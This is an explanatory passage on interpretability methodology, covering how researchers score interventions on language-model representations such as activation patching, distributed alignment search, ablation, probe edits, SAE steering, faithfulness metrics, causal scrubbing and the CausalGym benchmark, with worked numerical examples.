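# How to measure whether an intervention on a model's internal representations worked

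## What it means to intervene on a representation, and why results are often only examples

A neural network computes its output in stages, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers call this list a representation, a hidden state or an activation. Much research on language models consists of claims about what these lists represent, for example that part of a list encodes which country a sentence is about or whether the sentence is true. A direct way to test such a claim is an intervention, in which researchers change the numbers while the network runs, let the remaining stages continue from the changed values, and look at the output. If part of a list encodes the country, replacing it with the numbers for another country should change what the model gives as the capital, and little else.

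Most of this work is done in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Interventions provide much of the field's causal evidence, but their results are easy to overstate. Almost any large enough change to a network's internal values changes its output, and a researcher who tries enough prompts will find one where the change looks meaningful.

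### The parts of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. If each word in the prompt "The capital of France is" is one token, the prompt has five token positions. The model gives each position a starting vector that depends on the token there, then passes the five vectors through a stack of layers.

In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next (leaving out a rescaling operation) as

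$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the same set partway through the layer, once attention has made its contribution. The running sum goes by the name of residual stream. After ten layers, the vector at "France" is the starting vector plus twenty contributions, ten from attention and ten from MLPs. A layer and a position together pick out one such vector, and that pair is the site of an intervention.

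To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, which gives a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than that of "Lyon", the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability.

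### Four ways to intervene on one sentence

Activation patching needs two runs. The base run processes the France prompt, and the source run processes "The capital of Japan is". The researcher copies the vector at "Japan" after a layer such as layer 10 into the base run at "France", then runs the remaining layers. If "Tokyo" now has the top logit, the copied vector carried whatever the model uses to get from a country to its capital. How informative the result is depends on the layer and position. Copying the vector before the first layer is the same as replacing "France" with "Japan" in the prompt, and copying the vector at the last position after the last layer transfers the finished answer. In both cases the output must match the source run's.

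Copying the entire vector (whole-state patching) cannot separate the country from everything else the vector at "Japan" carries, such as the continent or the spelling. Distributed alignment search (DAS) copies only the part of the vector that lies in one subspace, a set of directions within it, from the source run to the base run. To find that subspace, the researcher writes down a hypothesised algorithm, such as "identify the country, then look up its capital", and an optimiser searches for a subspace whose replacement changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

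Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another input. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. If ablating one head lowers the logit for "Paris", that head contributed to the answer, but the drop alone doesn't show what the contribution was.

A third option is to edit a property with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a representation, such as whether the country is in Europe or Asia. High accuracy shows that the representation contains this information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model does, the researcher can edit the representation using the probe's weights. A linear probe has a weight vector $w$, and $x' = x + \alpha w$ moves the representation $x$ towards "Asia", with $\alpha$ setting the size of the move.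 If the later layers rely on the same direction, Asian capitals should become more likely relative to "Paris".

Steering often uses the same addition for a broader purpose, to push generated text towards a topic or a manner. The vector may be the average difference between representations of sentences about food and of similar sentences about something else. With that vector added at every position, the model might answer "Paris" and go on to the bakeries. Another source of steering edits is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Its first layer computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every feature, and its second layer adds up the features' directions $d_i$, weighted by those strengths, plus a constant $b$:

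$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

A penalty during training keeps most feature strengths at zero. The training data has no labels for the features, so a person or another language model has to name each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. To steer the model, the researcher sets one strength to a high value and puts the altered sum back in.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration of steering used an SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. One of the about 34 million features in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified that feature and let the public talk to the resulting model for 24 hours.

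Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives a few sample replies. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it looked like, it described the bridge.

Changing one feature had an impressive effect that anyone with a browser could see, but Anthropic's announcement does not quantify it. Anthropic wrote that replies to "most queries" began to mention the bridge, without giving the number of queries or replies. It also stressed that it had not used a system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's text) to tell the model to pretend to be a bridge. But it published no comparison of the two methods, so a reader cannot tell whether changing the feature works better or worse than a one-line instruction.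 Anthropic conceded that there were side effects when it warned that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring" ways, but it gave no measurements of them.

Templeton and colleagues made two claims about each feature they studied. The first was that the concept is present in the text when the feature is active, and the second was that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and it rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the label. These ratings measure what a feature responds to, so they don't show how often turning up the bridge feature makes the model talk about bridges. The researchers also say that they chose the features in this test for their straightforward interpretations, and they acknowledge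 in the abstract that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

The demonstration is still useful, because a few good cases are enough to show that such features exist in a large commercial model. That was the stated aim of the part of the paper that introduces the bridge feature. Showing that features give people control over models would also require counting the failures.

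### Why so few results came with a score

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) cited Golden Gate Claude as a compelling example showing that control is possible in certain cases. They named three causes for why so few studies went further.

Different methods describe representations using different sets of features. The logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, has one feature for each token in the model's vocabulary. A probe has one for each label in its training data. An SAE has thousands or millions, which people label afterward. "Turn up coffee" is therefore a different edit in each method, and some methods have no feature for some concepts. For example, Bhalla and colleagues could not steer text into French with the logit lens, presumably because no short list of tokens amounts to "write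 in French". Strengths are not comparable across methods either, since an $\alpha$ of 5 for a probe does not mean the same strength as an $\alpha$ of 5 for an SAE.

Their remedy was to describe every method in the same form. Each method converts the representation $x$ into features $z$, the researcher edits $z$, and a reverse mapping turns the edited features back into a vector $\hat{x}'$. For SAEs and lenses, the edit sets the chosen feature to $\alpha$ times the largest value in $z$. For probes and steering vectors, the edit is $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the probe's weights or the steering vector. Researchers can then measure the size of any edit as $\lVert \hat{x}' - x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, where 0.5 means the change is half as long as the original vector.

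The second cause is that the direction that best predicts a behaviour often differs from the direction that best changes it. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls this the predict/control discrepancy, and four earlier groups had reported it. It arises partly because a classifier picks up any signal that correlates with its target, including signals that play no part in the model's output.

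Wattenberg and Viégas suspected that transformers might be especially prone to the problem, and gave a hypothetical case. Suppose a layer only adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector, $t'_i = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$. If the direction $v$ marks toxic content in the current token, then $Av$ marks toxic content in the token before it. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt, where that token is a harmless function word, could easily learn $Av$, even though the toxicity of the next word may depend mostly on $v$. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose $v$ and $Av$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and the toxicity of the next word is 0.9 times the component along $v$ plus 0.1 times the component along $Av$. Subtracting $Av$ then lowers the probe's reading by 1 but the toxicity by only 0.1, while subtracting $v$ lowers the toxicity by 0.9 without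 changing the probe's reading.

They call the analysis speculative, and it isn't evidence about what real transformers do, but it shows how the same direction can produce an excellent probe and a nearly useless edit. Bhalla and colleagues found a milder case in practice. Their probes classified every test sentence correctly, but steering the text with them took larger edits than steering with the logit lens. They attributed this to spurious correlations in the training data.

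Their third cause was the lack of standard benchmarks for whether an intervention had succeeded. Each group that wanted to report a number had to invent its own prompts, metric and threshold for success. Metrics are especially hard to invent for abstract concepts. Counting mentions of a bridge is easy, but Templeton and colleagues found it difficult to measure rigorously how far a concept is present in a text. Barez and colleagues list four benchmarks that now test interventions (RAVEL, MIB, AxBench and SAEBench), but they find that researchers still use incompatible metrics for methods with overlapping uses. Researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, and steering vectors by the change in behaviour, although both can steer a model.

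Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied on vivid examples and pictures without checking that the examples were typical or that the method reflected the model. They warned that judging pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, even when no one intends it. One of their cautionary cases is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reset the models' parameters at random and found that many of the methods still produced nearly the same convincing maps. A plain edge detector, which involves no model, often produced similar ones.

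Interventions have an advantage over heatmaps here, because researchers have nothing to show unless the model's output changes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grants that causal methods state more falsifiable hypotheses than the work Leavitt and Morcos criticised, but finds that current methods still lack what a debugging claim would require: a stable causal unit, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Selective reporting has also continued despite the move to interventions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls evaluation on tasks that weren't cherry-picked "relatively uncommon", and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still count carefully selected examples and unreported failures among the field's problems.

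### What a score has to answer

The France and Japan prompts are enough to show what a score must settle if it is to improve on a good example.

1. Did the output move? The logit for "Tokyo" may rise a long way without overtaking "Paris".
2. Did it move as predicted? If the patch puts "Beijing" on top, the output moved and the hypothesis failed.
3. Did anything else change? If the claim is that a subspace holds the capital and nothing more, the patched model should still give the euro as the currency.
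4. Was the altered state one the model could reach? The vector at "Japan" at least arose on a real prompt. A vector pushed far along a probe's direction may resemble nothing the model ever produces.
5. Compared with what? Patching a random subspace of the same size might produce "Tokyo" now and then too.
6. How surely? One pair of prompts is an anecdote, and 500 pairs still need a margin of error.

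Barez and colleagues propose four causal tests that cover part of this ground. Let $M$ be the model's average performance on some behaviour, and $S$ the set of components under test. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when reference values replace the activations of $S$. Sufficiency is the share that remains when reference values replace everything except $S$:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without } S}}{M_{\text{intact}}} \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{M_{S \text{ alone}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

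If the intact model scores 0.8, falls to 0.2 without $S$ and reaches 0.4 on $S$ alone, necessity is 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.5. Both numbers measure how far the output moved. The interchange test measures whether it moved as predicted. It swaps activations between inputs that represent different behaviours and checks that the output follows the swap, much as in the France and Japan patch.

Specificity deals with side effects. It divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour $B$ by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours:

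$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here $s$ is the average drop in performance when reference values replace $S$. If the effect is 0.6 on the target and 0.3 and 0.1 on two controls, specificity is 0.6. This value depends heavily on which controls the researcher includes. It is also a share of the summed effects, so an intervention with an effect of 0.01 on the target and none on the controls gets a perfect 1. Because the formula averages each effect over prompts before taking the absolute value, an intervention that improves a control behaviour on half the prompts and damages it equally on the other half appears to have no effect on that behaviour.

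For a baseline, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to repeat the necessity and sufficiency tests on random sets of components of the same size. They handle much of the uncertainty outside the four tests, as a question of stability across random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts. None of the four tests checks whether the model could reach the altered state. This matters because necessity, sufficiency and specificity depend on the reference values that replace the activations. Zeros, averages and values from another prompt can give the same $S$ quite different scores.

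## Measuring how far an intervention moves the output

Much of the advice on scoring interventions comes from experiments on one small language task. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", since John is the one giving. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, performs it.

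They first measured the intact model on 100,000 such sentences, and how well it appeared to do depended on the metric. The logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, but the right name's average probability was 49%. These figures are compatible because a logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If "Mary" has 49%, "John" has about 1.4%, and tokens that are neither name share the other half. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task, possibly because it is easier for the right name to outscore one other name than the whole vocabulary.

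### Five measures of the same output

Patching experiments compare three runs. The clean run processes a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour, and the corrupted run processes an altered prompt on which it doesn't, for instance the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The patched run processes one of these prompts with some activations copied from the other. Researchers then score the output in one of five common ways:

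- Probability of the right answer, here $P(\text{Mary})$.
- Logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$.
- Log odds ratio, the change between two runs in $\log \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$. This logarithm equals the logit difference, so the log odds ratio is one run's logit difference minus the other's.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the clean run, $\sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$, which adds up over every token $t$ in the vocabulary and is 0 when the two distributions are identical.
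- Top-token accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest logit.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "the". Their logits are 5, 2 and 4 in the clean run, 2, 3 and 4 in the corrupted run, and 4, 2 and 4.5 after a patch.

| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share of the gap closed |
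|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Log odds ratio against the corrupted run | 4.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 1.14 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| "Mary" is the top token | yes | no | no | 0 |

Accuracy does not change here because "the" is still the top prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that all-or-nothing measures like this misassign credit when many components contribute. If the right answer starts 2.5 behind and three heads each add 1, patching any one head leaves accuracy unchanged, and if a researcher patches all three in turn, the last one appears to cause the whole improvement. They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

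Probability has a different problem: the same change in logit difference can change it by a lot or a little, depending on the starting point. With only two candidate tokens, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 takes the right answer from 27% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 6 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide harmful effects. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 small, which has two attention heads that reduce the model's preference for the right name in IOI. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads, which for a harmful head meant −0.027 or lower. The corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of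 the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and went undetected, whereas both were detected when the effect was measured by logit difference.

The choice of metric can also change where in the model a behaviour seems to be located. In factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda compared MLP effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference.

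Both papers prefer the logit difference, which is close to a linear function of the residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore adds 1 to the difference, whatever the other heads do. The difference also doesn't change when a head boosts all names equally. This helps when studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but the measure can't detect whether a patch has made the model stop producing names. KL divergence would detect that, along with every other change in the output, relevant or not, but it doesn't show which way the answer moved.

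### Normalised recovery

A logit difference of 2.0 after a patch means little without the values it started from and could have reached. Zhang and Nanda, following Wang and colleagues, therefore divide the distance that the patch moved the output by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{normalised recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

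If the clean value is 3.0, the corrupted value is −1.0 and the patched value is 2.0, the score is $(2.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75$, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean values. A patch that does nothing scores 0, and one that restores the clean value scores 1.

Scores below 0 or above 1 are valid. A patched value of −2.0 gives −0.25, because the patch moved the output further from the clean answer. A patched value of 4.0 gives 1.25, which can happen when a patch restores the components that favour the right answer but not those that oppose it.

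A middling score is harder to interpret, because a patch can produce one by breaking the model. Suppose a patch erases all of the model's information about the two names, so that their logits are equal and the logit difference is 0. The recovery is then $(0 + 1.0)/4.0 = 0.25$. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names, its logit difference is about −3.0, and the same patch scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately for this reason.

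Recovery is also unstable when the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is small, and one such prompt can dominate an average. For example, a patch might close 3.0 of a 4.0 gap on one prompt, for a recovery of 0.75. On another prompt, where the clean run scores 0.3 and the corrupted run 0.2, it might move the output by 0.3, for a recovery of 3. Averaging the two recoveries gives $(0.75 + 3)/2 = 1.88$, while dividing the total movement by the total gap gives $3.3/4.1 = 0.80$. The second calculation is much more stable, but it gives more weight to prompts with a large gap. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, instead clips each recovery to between 0 and 1, which keeps the scores bounded so that he can attach confidence intervals to them. Clipping turns the 3 into a 1, but it also makes an overshoot look like perfect recovery.

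### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

So far, the patched run has been a corrupted prompt with clean activations copied in, but researchers also copy corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments test different things. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

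They illustrate this with a circuit of three components, A, B and C, of which only C connects to the output. In an AND circuit, C is right only if both A and B are right. In an OR circuit, either is enough.

| Component patched | Clean copied into corrupted run | Corrupted copied into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone, AND circuit | no effect | breaks the behaviour |
| C, AND circuit | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
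| A or B alone, OR circuit | restores the behaviour | no effect |
| C, OR circuit | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |

In the AND circuit, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, so a researcher who only copies clean activations into a corrupted run will find C but miss A and B. In the OR circuit, corrupting A alone does nothing because B still supplies the right value, so copying corrupted activations into a clean run also misses A and B.

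Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND circuit with a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because its clean value already reflects everything upstream. Restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still receives the wrong second word. In a clean run, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion.

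A null result therefore doesn't prove that the patched component lacks relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching and related techniques for non-experts, describes clean-to-corrupted patching and takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. That inference fails in an AND circuit, where restoring component A alone changes nothing even though the model needs the information A carries.

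### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Two methods are commonly used to corrupt a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in 2022 to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The other replaces the key tokens with matching ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

Zhang and Nanda tested both noise and matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual prompts. With noise, restoring groups of five neighbouring MLP layers produced a clear peak around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had reported. With matched prompts, the peak almost vanished. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts.

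Their explanation is that noise puts the model into a state unlike any it has on real text, and they found some evidence for this in IOI. GPT-2 small produces the right name using attention heads called name movers, which copy whichever name they attend to. S-inhibition heads keep the name movers from attending to the repeated name. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. A matched corruption redirected this attention to the other name, as it should, but with noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then gave a normalised recovery of 1.04 with matched prompts but 0.49 with noise, so a researcher using noise would have concluded that these heads account for only half of the behaviour.

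Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda still recommend using matched prompts wherever they exist.

Patching from a matched prompt can only locate components that process what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, and patching from the Italian translation finds components that track the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds components that select which fact to recall. None of these comparisons would find a component that detects that the prompt is about a location.

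The choice of which tokens to corrupt also affects which heads the method finds. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the giver, their sweep over heads detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. For a first exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest narrow changes that isolate one property. To confirm a complete explanation, they suggest prompts that vary everything it mentions.

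### Self-repair

The OR circuit has counterparts in real models. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers during factual recall. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation for the compensation.

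Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is, because later layers compensate when it is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they replace about 70% of what the component contributed. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and later layers make up 1.4 when it is gone, the measured drop is only 0.6, less than a third of the head's contribution.

Later layers compensate by varying amounts, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying by a fixed factor. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on general training text rather than on a chosen task. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete on average. It varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later layers added back more than the head had contributed. Small sets of neurons were one cause. Another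 was that the model rescales the final vector to a standard size before computing logits. If removing a head makes that vector smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything else in it, including whatever else supports the right answer.

Measuring a head's direct effect on the output avoids part of the problem. Wang and colleagues did this with path patching, which changes what one component passes to a chosen destination while holding other heads at their original values, so backup heads cannot compensate. As a result, the score no longer measures what happens to the model when the head is missing.

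### Scoring a whole circuit

A circuit is a set of components hypothesized to perform a task together. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI with 26 attention heads, each active at particular token positions. They required the circuit to do the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for the task (circuit completeness), and contain nothing irrelevant (minimality).

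To measure faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare logit differences:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}}} \times 100\%$$

Faithfulness is Barez and colleagues' sufficiency ratio with performance measured by the logit difference. It is zero when the circuit gives both names the same logit, while normalised recovery is zero when the circuit scores the same as the corrupted run. If the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.0 and the corrupted run −1.0, faithfulness is 67% and normalised recovery is 75%.

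A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. For example, one name mover head might supply a logit difference of 3.0, while a backup head supplies 2.1 only when the name mover is missing. A circuit containing just the name mover is 100% faithful, but it omits the backup head. Removing the name mover from both the circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the model's logit difference falls only to 2.1 while the circuit's falls to 0. A completeness test therefore removes the same components from both and checks that their logit differences fall by similar amounts, ideally for many different choices of components.

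Tests of minimality must also account for backup heads. If the researcher adds the backup head to the circuit, it looks superfluous while the name mover is present, because removing it has an effect only once the name mover is gone. The IOI circuit did better on these criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but Wang and colleagues report that it failed their hardest tests.

Components that oppose the right answer can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. A circuit that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can match or exceed the full model's logit difference while leaving out much of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this problem as unsolved. Using KL divergence would penalise an overshoot, but it would also penalise changes unrelated to the task.

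### How much the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that go into such a score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or connections, what value to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and whether to change the circuit or the rest of the model. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same six choices.

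Miller and colleagues then rescored the IOI circuit using variations on Wang and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues had obtained a score of 87% by ablating components outside the circuit, at specific positions, with average activations from sentences containing three unrelated names.

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With position-specific connections, which match the original hypothesis most closely, the median was well above 100%.
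- Replacing averages with activations from a single other sentence lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole components.
- Ablating at every position, rather than only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered it consistently.
- Averaging over more sentences to compute the replacement values raised it steadily.
- Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher values than dividing one average by the other.

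Some versions fell below 0%. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with an average near 100% can therefore be far off on many of the sentences it is meant to explain. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to report the worst cases along with the average.

The differences are more than measurement noise, because each ablation removes different information. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences removes which name it carries but keeps the fact that it carries a name. Replacing it with zero removes both. A circuit tested with averages therefore only has to choose the right name, whereas one tested with zeros also has to work out that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide which of these tasks they mean, because the prompts alone don't determine it.

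Miller and colleagues also show that the bottom of the scale depends on which activations are used as replacements. Their example is a circuit in the model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced all the model's activations with averages, it got about 33% right, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about a different athlete, it got 0%, because the model gave that athlete's sport, which was always different from the correct answer. A score of 20% would therefore be below the first baseline but above the second.

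The wording of the prompts also affects the score. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored higher on sentences that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on those that name the giver second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for circuits that an algorithm selected in GPT-2, each limited to 5% of the model's connections. The circuit found on giver-second sentences had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those same sentences and 0.20 on giver-first ones. A circuit found on passive sentences scored −0.52 on them. These circuits may be too small for the task, but a researcher who had tested only one template would have reached a different conclusion.

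### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components belong to a circuit, but not what each one does. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests both. The researcher states what each component computes, then replaces its activation with one from any other input for which the swap should make no difference if the statement is true. Miller and colleagues give the example of a component that supposedly detects whether a number is even, so its activations on 4 and 10 should be interchangeable. For components outside the hypothesis, activations from any two inputs should be interchangeable.

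If the hypothesis is right, the model performs as well after all these swaps as before. The usual score uses the model's loss, a measure of prediction error that is lower for better predictions:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs, so that its predictions are as confident as before but unrelated to the inputs. With losses of 2.0 for the model, 6.0 for the shuffled outputs and 3.0 after scrubbing, the score is $(3.0 - 6.0)/(2.0 - 6.0) = 75\%$.

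That baseline is easy to beat, because confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. Consider a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, on which a model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.33, and the shuffled loss is 1.20. A scrubbed model that gave each answer a 50% probability on every question would have a loss of 0.69 and recover 58%, although its output would be the same for every question. The percentage can also fall below 0 or exceed 100. It is most useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model and data, and is a poor measure of what fraction of the mechanism a hypothesis explains. Because it compares average losses, gains on some inputs can offset damage on others.

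### CausalGym

The measures so far score an intervention that researchers have already chosen. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing methods of choosing one. It has 29 tasks on English grammar, 28 of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an earlier test suite for language models. Each task consists of pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in one feature and require different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

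Every method has to supply a single direction $a$ in the model's representation, scaled here to length 1. The benchmark then changes the base run's vector $x_b$ only along that direction, giving it the value from the source run's vector $x_s$:

$$x_b' = x_b + \big((x_s \cdot a) - (x_b \cdot a)\big)\,a$$

The score is the log odds ratio. If the model favours "is" by 9 to 1 before the intervention and "are" by 3 to 1 after it, the score is $\log(9 \times 3) = 3.3$. A score of 0 means no effect, and there is no upper limit. Arora and colleagues learned each direction from 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others. They did this at every layer and at each part of the sentence, took the best score at each layer, and averaged those scores over layers. Later benchmarks such as MIB instead count how often the output matches a prediction.

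They compared seven methods on nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. DAS learns the direction by training on the model's output after the intervention. Three others use only the activations and their labels: a linear probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adjusts that difference for how the activations vary. Two use the activations without labels. K-means finds two clusters, and PCA finds the direction of greatest variation. The seventh method, a random direction, was the baseline.

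Since DAS trains on the output, it might learn to produce any output at all. To check, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct words with arbitrary ones, "dog" for singular subjects and "give" for plural ones, a pairing that no model has a mechanism for. They then subtracted each method's score on these control labels from its score on the real ones. They called the result selectivity, but this reference uses that word in a different sense elsewhere, so the table calls it the adjusted score.

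| Method | Score, 70M model | Adjusted, 70M | Score, 6.9B model | Adjusted, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 7.60 | 2.87 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.12 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

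On the raw score DAS won on every model, with the probe second and the difference in means third. A score of 9.95 means that the intervention typically multiplied the odds by about 21,000, against about 30 for the probe. The controls removed most of that lead. DAS stayed narrowly ahead on the three smallest models, and the probe overtook it from 160 million parameters up. On the three largest, so did the difference in means. The comparison favours the probe slightly, since on all but the three smallest models Arora and colleagues reported the better of two versions of it. (An adjusted score can exceed the raw one because some patches push the control words the wrong way.)

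DAS also found an effect in a newly initialised model that had learned no grammar. On the trained model, however, it largely agreed with the probe about which parts of the sentence mattered at each layer, so its findings about where a feature is located seem more trustworthy than the size of its scores. The log odds ratio has no upper limit that would show when a score is too large for the mechanism it supposedly measures. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the published scores with those for copying the whole state, and they attribute DAS's higher scores largely to its training objective.

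## Checking the output against a hypothesised algorithm

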